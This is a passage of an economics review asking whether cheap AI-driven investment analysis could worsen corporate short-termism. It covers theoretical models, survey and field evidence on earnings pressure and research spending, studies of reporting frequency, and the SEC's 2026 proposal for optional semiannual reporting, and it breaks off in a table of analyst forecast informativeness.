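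Cheap AI analysis could loosen the trap by making informed investors less scarce. In the model, the reward for shortening a project shrinks as informed investors' capital grows relative to the random trading that hides what they know, and it disappears when they have enough capital to make every price informative. But each informed investor in the model can study only one company and hold only one unit of shares. AI clearly relaxes the first limit but does little about the second, because a fund that can analyse a thousand companies overnight still needs money to buy their shares and hold them. If AI instead gives investors more ways to profit quickly, it raises the cost of tying up money in slow projects, which would tighten the trap.

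### Investors who look behind a bad quarter

Information can also protect long projects. von Thadden (1995), in *Long-Term Contracts, Short-Term Investment and Monitoring*, models companies that avoid profitable long projects because they fear that outside investors will withdraw funding too early. Long-term contracts do not always solve this, because investors know less about the projects than the companies do. Monitoring by investors can overcome the bias towards short projects, even though their incentives to monitor are imperfect.

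Another invented example shows why, and where AI might matter. Half of all long projects are good. A good project has a bad first year 60% of the time, and a poor project 90% of the time, so after a bad first year the chance that the project is good is 40%. Continuing costs 50 and brings in 110 if the project is good and nothing otherwise. The expected return is 44, less than the cost, so the investor stops. Now suppose the investor can commission a review that is right 80% of the time. After a favourable review, the chance that the project is good rises to 73% and the expected return to 80, so the investor continues. Being able to commission a review is worth about 13 to the investor before paying for it. If a review costs 20, the investor won't commission one, and a company that foresees this chooses a short project. If AI cuts the cost to 5, the investor commissions the review and more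 good projects survive.

The review is useful only if it gives the investor information about the project that the bad year's results did not. A tool that delivered those results three weeks sooner would only speed up the withdrawal. The type of investor matters too. Stein suggests that Japanese managers in the 1980s may have worried less about share prices because their lenders, often banks in the same industrial group, knew the companies well. A bank or large shareholder that is tied to a company for years has more use for a careful review than a fund that can sell tomorrow.

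Pressure from investors can also be healthy. Jensen and like-minded economists argued that managers who complain about investors mostly want freedom to spend on projects that serve themselves. Companies cut costs and investment after debt-heavy buyouts, and Stein notes that this fits either view, because investors may have stopped waste or managers may have dropped good projects that they could not explain. The two views differ on whether outsiders can tell good spending from bad, the ability AI would need to improve.

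### What each model would lead one to observe

Because the models rely on different mechanisms, they predict different changes in company data as near-term analysis gets cheaper:

- In Stein's model, if share prices start to react more strongly to earnings, mature companies cut spending that the accounts do not show separately, such as customer service, while spending on factories holds up. Studies that rely on reported investment would miss much of the damage.
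- Edmans and colleagues' model implies less intangible investment where AI sharpens estimates of current earnings, and more where it improves estimates of long-run value. Companies with excellent projects, or managers who care little about the share price, barely change.
- Under Gigler and colleagues' assumptions, companies whose shareholders trade often switch to quicker projects. Total investment may not fall, because the quick and slow projects cost the same, so researchers would need to measure how long projects take to pay off. Companies with patient shareholders only drop some bad projects.
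- Dow and colleagues' model predicts shorter projects even at companies whose managers have long horizons, with no gain in how informative the average share price is. More companies would stay private.
- If von Thadden's mechanism dominates, companies with closely involved investors keep their funding after a bad quarter, and they take on longer projects as monitoring gets cheaper. Companies with distant, scattered shareholders would not benefit in the same way.

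## Surveys and field studies of whether market pressure cuts research and investment

Most of the models in the last section assume that managers will give up something of real value to please investors. Researchers have tested this assumption by surveying executives and by comparing companies under more and less pressure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and predates generative AI. It can show whether managers respond to near-term pressure, but not whether AI adds to that pressure.

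### What finance chiefs said they would do

Later studies of short-termism usually start from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's 2005 survey paper, *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They emailed 3,174 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, and got 267 answers. Another 134 people completed the survey on paper at a conference in New York in November 2003. The overall response rate was 10.4%. Most of the published figures cover the 312 companies that were clearly listed on a stock exchange, which were larger and more profitable than the average listed company. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

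Respondents were asked what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% agreed that it might delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. Only 8% said that it might change accounting assumptions.

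Another question was closer to the definition of short-termism because it fixed the project's value. In the scenario, the company's cost of capital is 12% a year, a new project of the same risk returns 16%, and analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. Taking on the project lowers this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Respondents estimated the chance that their company would take on the project in each of four situations.

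| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The fall from 80% to 59% is the most telling result in the survey, because the project is identical in the first two rows except that in the second it makes the company miss the forecast. Graham and colleagues expected more managers to accept the project in the last row, since a company already 50 cents short would lose little more by missing by 60. Fewer did, which suggests that lower earnings worried respondents even when the target was out of reach.

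Technology companies were more cautious, with a 51% chance of going ahead in the second row, compared with 61% for other companies. Companies that gave analysts a lot of earnings guidance were also more cautious, at 56% compared with 64% for those that gave little.

Most respondents (78%) said they would give up some value for smoother earnings. The amount was "small" for 52% of all respondents, "moderate" for 24% and "large" for only 2%.

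### How far to trust the answers

Executives may not do what they say. Graham and colleagues also concede that respondents may have repeated what they learned in business school, and that the 10% who answered may differ from the rest. They found no important differences between early and late respondents, which is mildly reassuring. People tend to hide behaviour that looks bad, so the true figures could be higher. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have found it easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the books.

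The survey question behind the 80% figure put research, advertising and maintenance together, so an executive who would only postpone repainting a factory could have agreed. Delaying a project also costs owners much less than rejecting it. If the example project from the first section starts three months late and nothing else changes, its value to the owners falls by about 0.7, from 36.

The survey also included 46 private companies, which have no traded shares. Some 86% of them said they might cut discretionary spending and 59% that they might delay a project, slightly more than among listed companies. In the second row of the table, the private companies averaged 63%, against 59%. One finance chief at a private company said it had to smooth its earnings so that its bank did not get nervous. With so few private companies the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lenders and internal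 budgets create earnings pressure too. The survey cannot show how much the stock market adds to that pressure.

### Listed companies against private ones

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, used private companies to estimate how listed companies would invest if they weren't listed. Their data on private companies covered 2001 to 2011 and came from Sageworks, which collects companies' accounts from accounting firms. They paired listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. On average, the private companies added 6.8% of their total assets a year to fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, while the listed companies added 3.7%.

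Private companies also responded more to investment opportunities. Asker and colleagues measured opportunities by sales growth, because private companies have no Tobin's Q. When sales growth was ten percentage points higher, investment was higher by about 1.2% of assets at private companies and 0.3% at listed ones.

Other possible explanations are that private owners overspend or that managers of listed companies are lazy. To separate these from short-termism, the researchers looked at how strongly each industry's share prices react to earnings news. In industries where prices did not react, investment responded equally to sales growth at listed and private companies. Where prices reacted more strongly, listed companies' investment responded less, while private companies' response did not change. Stein's model predicts this pattern. The researchers also followed companies that went public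 without raising new money. These companies invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before listing than afterwards.

The comparison still assumes that listed and private companies of the same size and industry differ mainly in short-term pressure, but the private companies in the matched sample were also younger and had more debt and less cash. The investment gap comes from companies that invest heavily. The median private and listed companies both invested little, and the difference between them was much smaller.

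Company size matters more for the wider question. About 71% of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of listed companies. Investment responded weakly to sales growth at listed companies in nine of the ten size groups, but the largest tenth responded more strongly than the private companies in the sample. Companies in that largest group do a large part of all corporate investment.

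The Sageworks data do not include research spending, so the study offers little evidence about research. Asker and colleagues cite Bernstein, who found that going public leaves the number of a company's patents unchanged but makes its inventions less novel. They also cite contrary evidence. Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural-gas producers respond more than private ones to changes in the gas price. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan found no productivity gains at US manufacturers after they left the stock market, although gains would be expected if listing had been holding them back.

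### When a chief executive's shares are about to vest

Comparing the same company at different times avoids some of these problems. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that vest, meaning the executive can sell or use them only after a set date. A chief executive who is about to sell cares more about this quarter's share price. Boards usually fix the dates years ahead, so the dates should have little to do with the company's current opportunities.

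*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used this timing with US data from 2006 onwards. When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of their shares. Annualized growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. For a company with $10 billion of assets, this would be about $20 million a year.

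Other behaviour in the same quarter fits the idea that these executives wanted a higher share price. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts, and companies were more likely to issue good news about coming earnings. The chief executives tended to sell their shares just after such news. Companies were also more likely to beat the consensus earnings forecast by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat it by a wide one.

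Edmans and colleagues consider two other explanations. The first is that boards might have timed the vesting dates to fall when investment opportunities were declining. But the result held when the analysis included only shares granted at least two years earlier, and few boards could forecast a weak quarter that far ahead. The second is that the approaching sale might have pushed executives who normally overspend to cut waste. In that case one might expect savings elsewhere too, but operating costs relative to sales did not change. The effect was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have a reason to study long-run value.

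These checks are indirect, because researchers can see how much a company invests but not how good the abandoned projects were. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, 2019) makes the same point about the whole field, arguing that proving pay causes an action does not prove that the action erodes long-term value. There is firmer evidence that pay affects investment. Ladika and Sautner studied an accounting rule change that led some companies to let options vest early, and they also found that investment fell.

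### Shareholders who will soon leave

In some of the models, the pressure comes from impatient shareholders. Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2017), in *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, studied companies around the time they joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. Joining changes who owns a company for reasons largely unrelated to its research plans. When more short-term institutional investors bought in, a company was more likely to cut research to report higher earnings and beat forecasts, and its share price rose. The research cuts, higher earnings and higher share price all reversed when those investors left.

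The reversal is good evidence that these companies had not simply run out of things to research. It also limits the likely harm, because a company that restores its budget after a few years has lost time and perhaps some staff, but not the whole programme. The published version of *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* compares newly added companies with large increases in short-term ownership to those with small increases. This comparison still has a weakness, because short-term investors don't control which companies join the index but do choose which of them to buy, and they may favour companies that are already about to report good earnings.

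### Buying a cent of earnings

A company can also raise its earnings per share by buying back its own shares. Suppose it has 100 million shares and will earn $100 million, or $1.00 a share, when analysts expect $1.01. It can meet that forecast by buying back about a million shares. At $20 a share, this costs about $20 million, which the company can no longer spend on machines or research.

SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term* describes a study by Ersahin and his coauthors that followed US manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2013. Total factor productivity, a measure of output relative to all inputs, fell by about 1.3% in the three years after companies made buybacks of this kind. Managers cut investment at good and bad plants alike, and concentrated cuts in technical and supervisory staff at the most productive plants. If they had dropped only their worst projects, productivity should have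 stayed level or risen. Cuts were better targeted in states with weaker unions, so labour rules explain part of the damage.

*Innovation Under Pressure* (2024) finds more favourable effects from the same kind of buyback. It uses a regression discontinuity to compare companies just short of an earnings target, which have a strong reason to buy back shares, with companies just above it, which do not but should otherwise be similar. Companies with this incentive went on to produce patents that were cited more and worth more. The gains came mainly from companies already good at turning research spending into patents, which reorganised their research without cutting it.

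The studies measure different things, so both could be right. A research department can improve by dropping its weakest projects, while a factory that goes without new machines becomes less efficient. Together, the studies suggest that not every response to earnings pressure is a loss. Averages can also mislead, because the benefits in *Innovation Under Pressure* went to companies that were already good at research.

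### More analysts, fewer patents?

Research on analyst coverage is the part of this literature closest to cheap AI analysis, because AI works somewhat like many extra analysts. Analysts choose which companies to cover, so researchers often study brokers that merge or close, when a company may lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

He and Tian's 2013 study *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* used broker closures and mergers, along with other methods, and found that more analyst coverage causes companies to produce fewer patents and those patents to be cited less often by later ones. They argue that analysts put too much pressure on managers to meet near-term goals. But Derrien and Kecskés, also in 2013, used broker closures and mergers to show that companies invest less in total after losing an analyst. They attribute this to investors knowing less about the company and charging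 more for capital.

In a 2019 study of US companies from 1990 to 2012, Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats separated the effects of pressure and information by looking at several ways to innovate. Companies with more analysts cut their own research spending, which the researchers attributed to pressure. But these companies also bought more innovative companies and invested more in start-ups, which the researchers attributed to better information. On balance, companies with more analysts had more patents, more citations and more novel inventions.

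The 2013 and 2019 results on patents contradict each other. The difference matters for AI, whose effect on investment also depends on which kind of information it improves. The 2019 study shows that innovation can rise even as research spending falls, because companies can buy others' inventions.

### Which inventions listed companies make

Companies under short-term pressure might keep up their patent counts while giving up on harder problems. Shi, Sampson and colleagues examined this in *The Changing Nature of Firm Innovation* (Management Science, 2026), using the patents of thousands of US public companies from 1997 to 2015. They measured an invention's influence by how far later patents built on it, and its novelty by whether it combined technological concepts in new ways. Companies under stronger short-term pressure produced fewer influential and fewer novel inventions, according to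 INFORMS's summary, *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies' Long-Term Innovation Prospects* (2026). To test for causation, the researchers used changes in institutional ownership, mergers, and moves between private and public ownership.

The INFORMS announcement gives the direction of this effect but not its size. Shi and colleagues also found that public companies' overall share of the most influential patents stayed constant, while fewer companies produced them. Venture-backed start-ups and other non-public companies did not appear to make up fully for the shift. Market pressure may have pushed many ordinary listed companies out of ambitious research. Alternatively, the strongest companies may have pulled ahead because of advantages such as scale and data, and the others sensibly stopped competing. The constant share is also consistent with little damage to the economy as a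 whole.

### What it might cost the whole economy

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, the published version of the working paper, combines company data with a model of economic growth to estimate the total effect. The data cover about 1,500 large US companies between 1990 and 2018. Far more companies land just above analysts' profit forecasts than just below them. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, and growth in patents over the next four years was 23% lower. The patent gap was less than half as large, relative to normal variation, when he weighted patents by market value or citations. He found no clear gap in spending on buildings and equipment, where cuts raise this year's profit much less.

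Terry cautions that meeting a forecast does not itself cause these differences. Some companies met the forecast because they had cut research, so the gap helps detect such cuts but does not show how much research the whole economy loses. Managers had a motive to meet forecasts. Those who just met the forecast were paid 3.6% more than those who just missed it, about half the difference he reported in the working paper, and were less likely to leave the company in the following year.

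In the model, boards penalise missed profit targets to stop managers overspending on research. The penalties raise the average company's value by about 1%, so they would not count as short-termism by the company under the definition used here. But research also benefits other companies and consumers, who don't pay the innovator for those benefits. Less research therefore slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and reduces welfare by about 1%. Over twenty years, the slower growth leaves the economy about 1% smaller.

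This is the best available estimate of the total cost, but it depends heavily on the model. In Terry's model, companies gain from profit pressure partly because he assumes that boards choose it to maximise value. If investors impose more pressure than boards want, as in Stein's model, owners lose too. The estimate also depends on the quality of the lost research. When Terry let the quality of projects vary in ways only managers can see, the welfare loss fell to a little over half a percent.

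### The sceptics' case and the replies

Steven Kaplan's 2018 paper *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* points out that critics have accused US companies of short-termism for decades. If they had been right in the 1980s, US companies should have been doing badly by the time he wrote, but profits were close to record highs and investors were paying high prices for shares. Kaplan also argues that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned exceptional returns by backing young companies that took them on. On average, the funds had not done so since the late 1990s.

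Mark Roe's 2022 book *Missing the Target* adds economy-wide evidence. Business research spending in the United States has grown faster than the economy. Capital spending weakened after the financial crisis, but it also weakened in rich countries where stock markets matter less. Companies financed many of their buybacks with low-interest debt, so the buybacks did not simply take money from investment. Investors have also paid very high prices for companies such as Amazon that put growth ahead of profit for years.

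However, the effects that researchers estimate, such as 0.05 percentage points of annual GDP growth, are too small to see in national totals. High profits do not settle the question either, because in Terry's model profit pressure raises company value while society loses. The venture capital test has the same limitation, because a fund cannot collect the benefits that spill over to other companies. The largest companies also weigh heavily in national totals. Asker and colleagues found that the largest listed companies respond strongly to investment opportunities, and Roe's examples come from those companies. Total research could therefore rise even if there is a real problem among smaller listed companies, but the rise does count against the broader claim that stock markets are holding back corporate research in general.

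Lucian Bebchuk's 2013 article *The Myth that Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* argues against protecting directors from shareholders and takeovers, a remedy favored by many who worry about short-termism. Bebchuk argues that even if some short-termism exists, protection lets poor managers stay, and that the evidence links it to lower company value. He also draws on joint work with Brav and Jiang on about 2,000 campaigns by activist hedge funds, which found no decline in companies' operating performance over the following five years. By contrast, Columbia Business School's *Myopic Management* (2020) reports that the school's Daniel Keum found that a focus on short-term earnings reduces innovation and that state laws against hostile takeovers can help. These results need not conflict, because a company may produce more patents when its board is protected and still be worth less to its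 owners. Evidence of short-termism is therefore not enough to justify shielding boards.

Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales reported in 2013 that companies with more institutional shareholders innovate more, after allowing for research spending. They also found that chief executives at these companies were less likely to lose their jobs when profits fell. They argue that institutions can tell bad luck from bad management, which makes risky projects safer for the person who approves them. This is close to the monitoring mechanism in von Thadden's model. The study groups all institutions together, while Cremers and colleagues single out those that trade quickly. The two sets of results suggest that a large shareholder's effect depends on how long it stays and how much it learns about the company.

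### How large the effects are

The best-supported finding is that some managers trim spending that lowers current profit when profit is close to a forecast or they are about to sell shares. The survey answers, the gap at the forecast line and the vesting study all support this, and their weaknesses differ enough that one shared flaw probably doesn't explain all three. The cuts are large enough to matter to a research department but much too small to explain a general decline in long-term investment.

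The gap in investment between private and listed companies is 3.1% of assets a year, about fifteen times the fall that goes with a typical increase in vesting shares. The two figures cover different kinds of investment, and a vesting date adds only a little to the pressure that a listed company already faces. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from differences other than market pressure. The survey also suggests this, since its private companies reported just as much willingness to cut spending.

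It is less certain whether the cuts destroy value. The most direct evidence that they do is the fall in plant productivity, which applies to manufacturers that bought back shares to reach a target. The patent studies have conflicting results. The estimate that short-termism lowers the economy's welfare by about 1% comes from a model. The loss could be half as large, or it could be larger if boards do not control the pressure.

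The finding most relevant to cheap AI analysis is that listed companies lag private ones in investment only where share prices react to earnings news. If AI strengthens that reaction, the field evidence suggests that firms would make more cuts, mostly to research and other spending that immediately reduces profit, and mostly outside the largest companies. But the same evidence suggests that long-term shareholders and well-informed analysts support innovation, and AI could make it cheaper to invest and analyze companies as they do.

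## What happened when companies had to report more or less often

Changes in reporting rules are the closest historical parallel to cheap AI analysis. When a regulator makes companies publish results every three months instead of every six or twelve, investors know more about the near term, but the companies' opportunities don't change. If Gigler and colleagues' model is right, companies with impatient shareholders should then favour projects that pay off quickly.

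### The American move to quarterly reports

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, began requiring annual financial statements in 1934, half-yearly ones in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970. Many companies already reported more often than the SEC required. The New York Stock Exchange had pushed its listed companies towards quarterly reports since the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90% of the active domestic ones published them. The American Stock Exchange only started pushing for them in 1962. Each SEC change therefore forced only some companies to report more often.

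In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2017, published in the Accounting Review in 2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared 545 companies that had to report more often with 545 of similar size and industry that already reported quarterly. They followed each pair for up to five years before and after the change. Annual capital spending at the companies forced to change fell by 1.9% of total assets relative to the others. That is more than a fifth of the average in the wider sample, which was 8.6% of assets. The cut was still there three to five years after the change.

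Three to five years after companies began reporting more often, their return on assets was 1.4 percentage points lower and their sales growth 5.8 points lower, relative to the comparison companies. If investment had fallen only because frequent reports stopped managers from wasting money, the companies should have produced as much as before with fewer assets. Kraft and colleagues also estimated how much of the payoff from new equipment reaches profits within a year in each industry. Investment fell by about 3% of assets in industries where little of the payoff comes that soon, and did not change significantly in the others, which fits the models of short-termism well.

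The companies forced to change had been growing faster and earning more than the comparison companies. Fast growers tend to slow down whatever the reporting rules, which would lower investment, sales growth and profitability all at once. But capital spending still fell by 1.8% of assets when the researchers also matched companies on profitability, debt, growth opportunities and earlier investment. The size of the effect is harder to accept, because it is well over half of the 3.1% gap that Asker and colleagues found between private and listed companies, which differ in much more than how often they report. The study also cannot show what happened to research spending, because more than 80% of the observations had no figure for it.

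In the models, managers cut investment because share prices react sooner to poor results. But *The effect of reporting frequency on the timeliness of earnings* (Butler, Kraft and Weiss) found little difference between quarterly and half-yearly reporters in how quickly prices absorbed earnings between 1950 and 1973. Prices absorbed earnings faster after companies chose to report more often, but not after companies were required to. Investment may therefore have fallen for reasons other than the share price, such as boards and lenders reading the new reports, or the measure may miss sharp reactions to a single bad quarter.

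### Britain's short statements

European lawmakers considered requiring full quarterly accounts in 2004 but rejected the idea, partly out of concern about short-termism. Instead, they required companies to publish "interim management statements" between half-yearly reports, explaining important events and describing their financial position in general terms. Britain applied the rule to financial years starting from 20 January 2007 and dropped it in November 2014, so researchers could study the effects of both introducing and removing it.

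*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) compared British companies that had to start issuing statements with companies that already issued them voluntarily. The main data run from 2005 to 2010 and exclude financial companies. The researchers found that the requirement had no effect on capital spending, research, intangible assets or total buildings and equipment. The result held in biotechnology and oil, where investments take a long time to pay off, and when the researchers replaced 2008 to 2010, which included the financial crisis, with 2011 to 2013.

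The statements contained little that could put pressure on anyone. In 2008, 94% of the companies newly under the rule issued statements that left out sales, earnings or both. Among companies that had already been reporting voluntarily, the share publishing both figures each quarter fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010. But the share of all companies giving investors guidance on annual sales or earnings rose from 28% to 50%, so some near-term information increased.

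After Britain dropped the requirement, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped issuing the statements by October 2016. Practitioners told Nallareddy and colleagues that investors might read stopping as a sign of weak prospects, and that companies already had the internal systems to produce the statements. Investment did not rise at the companies that stopped, but this is weak evidence that stopping has no effect. The test compares only one year before the change with one year after, and few investment programmes change that fast.

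### Manipulation across the European Union

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and colleagues, 2017) studied the same type of statement across the European Union and reached a less comforting result. It looked for "real activities manipulation", meaning changes to actual business decisions that flatter reported profit, such as cutting discretionary spending or producing more than the company can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 100. If it makes and sells 100 units, the full 100 counts against profit. If it makes 125 units and sells 100, accounting rules put a fifth of the fixed costs into the value of unsold stock, and profit rises by 20.

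This manipulation increased at companies that had to move from half-yearly reports to quarterly statements, compared with matched companies. In a summary for the Technical University of Munich, Ernstberger (2016) adds that the increase was larger where investors put more pressure on the share price, and that operating performance first rose and then fell. One would expect this sequence if managers were raising current profits at the expense of later ones, as in Stein's model.

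Nallareddy and colleagues raise serious doubts about the data. The database behind the study fills in missing quarterly figures by splitting half-yearly ones, so a company with half-year earnings of £10 million appears to have earned £5 million in each quarter. The companies under the new rule also came from different countries than the comparison group, and those countries may have differed in other ways. In one of the study's tables, estimated manipulation is more than one and a half times earnings, which is hard to believe. Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for Britain using reporting data they had collected by hand, and found no increase in manipulation. This does not rule out an increase elsewhere in Europe, but the European result is the least secure of the three.

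### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is that American companies had to publish sales and profits, while British ones could describe their business in a few pages, as most did. Kraft and colleagues argue that the British rule therefore didn't really test the theory, in which investors misread low early profits as a sign of a bad project. Nallareddy and colleagues also ran their test on only the companies that published figures, and again found no effect on investment. But those were only about 4% of the companies newly under the British rule, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

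A weakness of this explanation is that Ernstberger reports manipulation rose more where the statements were less informative. If vague statements create less pressure, one would expect manipulation to have risen less there.

The studies also measure different things. A company can delay buying laboratory equipment for a few weeks to meet a target and still invest the same amount over the year. Manipulation can therefore increase while total investment stays the same, so the European and British results conflict less than they appear to.

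Kraft and colleagues think their estimate may be a lower bound for today, because investors and managers have become more concerned with short-term share prices since 1970. But Nallareddy and colleagues think markets have changed too much for results from 1970 and earlier to be a good guide. Chief executives now have shorter tenures, and activist hedge funds have appeared. The American study has the better design for this question, but its companies were small, with median assets of $25 million, and the last rule change it studied was more than half a century ago.

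The American case is probably the closer parallel for AI, because alternative data and AI forecasts also give investors numbers. The evidence that reporting numbers more often reduces investment is reasonably strong, but it comes mostly from one old episode.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). A company that did so would replace its three quarterly Form 10-Q reports with one report on a new Form 10-S, covering the first six months. The annual report would cover the rest of the year.

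The SEC wants to reduce companies' costs and short-term pressure, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins also hopes that lighter rules will persuade more companies to list. Uyeda argues in *Statement by Commissioner Uyeda on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that each company should choose the reporting period that suits its business, and that investors can show whether they agree by buying or selling its shares. The choice would then depend partly on the investors whose impatience the proposal is meant to counter.

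Companies that switch to semiannual reports could still publish first- and third-quarter results in press releases, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. Many will probably do so at first, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), partly because releasing results opens the periods in which insiders can trade and companies can buy back shares. If they do, short-term pressure may hardly change.

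Almost everyone who commented on the SEC's proposal for less frequent reporting opposed it. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the accounting professor Tzachi Zach had classified 11,997 individual comment letters by 9 July, and roughly 97% opposed the proposal. Nearly 60,000 other people sent form letters, all opposed. When the SEC asked a similar question in 2018, only 43% of respondents objected to less frequent reports. Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, says the proposal has drawn more opposition than any other federal rule proposal.

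People who write to a regulator are rarely a fair sample, and organised campaigns sent most of these letters. But in a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, 62% were also opposed. These professionals have an interest in keeping the reports they work with.

Their arguments deserve more weight than the count. The Investment Adviser Association told the SEC that long-term investors also need regular figures, to track a company's debt, cash and management performance. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) adds that fewer reports would make trends harder to spot in time. This fits von Thadden's model, in which investors who understand a project are more willing to keep funding it after a bad year. Four Wharton professors (Catherine Schrand, Christina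 Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert) argue that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

The SEC had still not adopted the rule when that article appeared on 24 November. Sarah McVay, an accounting professor at the University of Washington, told CFO Dive in the summer that she expected it to go ahead despite the opposition. Daniel Brinks, a former SEC enforcement accountant, thinks such one-sided comments make a legal challenge more likely.

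### If investors can estimate sales every week

Weekly sales estimates from card payments would weaken the protection that the proposal offers slow projects. Suppose, as an invented example, that investors' uncertainty about a company's first-quarter sales has a standard deviation of 5%, and that an estimate from card payments has a typical error of 2.5%. Investors who weigh the estimate correctly will move their forecast 80% of the way to it, since 5² / (5² + 2.5²) is 0.8. If these investors set the share price, dropping the first-quarter report removes only a fifth of the price's response to first-quarter sales.

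However, card data track sales, not profits, and do not show whether a company has postponed some of its research. Moving a research purchase from March to April raises first-quarter profit but leaves half-year profit unchanged, so a company that publishes profits only twice a year has no reason to do it. Half-yearly reporting could therefore still protect spending that outsiders cannot see, even if it did little for projects whose sales come late. That protection would shrink if AI also became good at estimating companies' costs.

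Fewer official reports would also make private data more valuable to the investors who can afford it. The CFP Board, which certifies US financial planners, warned the SEC that less frequent reporting would push the market towards less standardised private sources and put retail investors at a disadvantage. The Investment Adviser Association made a similar point about smaller advisory firms. CFA Institute reports that its members worry about wider information gaps between types of investors, and between investors and managers. These are predictions, and nobody has measured the effect.

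A wider gap could also hurt long-term investment, because less-informed investors charge more for capital. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), as summarised by Nallareddy and colleagues, found that the cost of equity fell by more than 0.6 percentage points when US companies reported more often. If that fall fully reversed, an 8% discount rate would become 8.6%, and the example project from the first section would be worth about 32 to its owners instead of 36. Projects with later payoffs would lose a larger share of their value.

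### What investors did between reports

Evidence from places and periods with fewer reports suggests that investors who wait longer for a company's figures look for substitutes rather than become more patient. Arif and De George found that in countries without mandatory quarterly reporting, share prices overreacted to the earnings of US companies, apparently because investors short of local news relied too heavily on foreign results. Better estimates from alternative data might reduce such mistakes, which would make prices more accurate without lengthening anyone's time horizon.

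British investors also reacted to the interim statements, even though these were short. Rahman, Schleicher and Walker found unusual price movements and trading on the days when companies issued them, and the price changes helped predict annual earnings.

After 2014, the companies that stopped issuing statements were more likely to lose analysts, but the remaining analysts' forecasts did not become less accurate. Nallareddy and colleagues infer that these analysts found the information elsewhere, but the study does not identify the other sources, and the result comes from only 45 companies. The result suggests that professionals could make up for the missing statements before generative AI, although fewer were willing to do so for a given company. None of these studies measured how much of the missing information alternative data replaced.

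### How far the parallel with AI goes

Changes in how often companies report offer evidence on how managers respond when investors know more about the near term, but almost none on whether AI makes investors neglect the long term. Quarterly reports add near-term figures without making it easier to study a company's prospects ten years out, whereas AI could make both easier to analyze. Companies also prepare their own reports and release them to everyone on the same day, while alternative data come from outside the company, contain errors and reach paying customers first. Managers may find such data harder to manipulate, but they also can't stop their release.

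The SEC's proposal could provide a better test. If the SEC adopts it, researchers could compare companies that switch to half-yearly reports in industries where card payments reveal sales, such as restaurants, with companies that switch in industries where they don't, such as industrial machinery. If investment rose only in the second group, it would suggest that outside data had kept up the pressure on companies in the first. Companies would choose whether to switch, so the comparison would need care. Another problem is that very few might switch, judging by Britain's experience.

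## Analysts' forecasts after alternative data and generative AI

Analysts publish dated forecasts for particular years, which anyone can later compare with the results. These forecasts can therefore provide a more direct test of whether better near-term information makes people worse at judging the distant future.

### How much of the future analysts can explain

The Journal of Finance published Frésard and colleagues' study of the horizon effect in June 2024. The July 2021 draft uses 9.1 million forecasts of US companies' annual earnings between 1983 and 2017. About 4.3 million of them were for less than a year ahead, 1.3 million for more than two years ahead, and only about 100,000 for more than four years ahead.

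Frésard and colleagues measure the informativeness of an analyst's forecasts, meaning how much of the difference in later earnings between firms the forecasts explain. Suppose an analyst covers three companies that later earn 4%, 8% and 12% of their assets. If she forecast 2%, 6% and 10%, her informativeness is 100%, because she got the differences exactly right even though every forecast was 2 points too low. If she forecast 2%, 10% and 6%, it is 25%. They calculate this figure for each analyst on each day and at each horizon up to five years, which gives them almost 66 million observations.

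The measure ignores errors that are the same for every company, so analysts' general optimism does not distort it. But an analyst who misjudged a whole industry could still score 100%. Chance also raises scores. The average analyst covers only about eight companies, and random forecasts for that many would score about 14% on average.

| How far ahead the forecast looks | Average informativeness, 1983–2017 |
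|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 80% |
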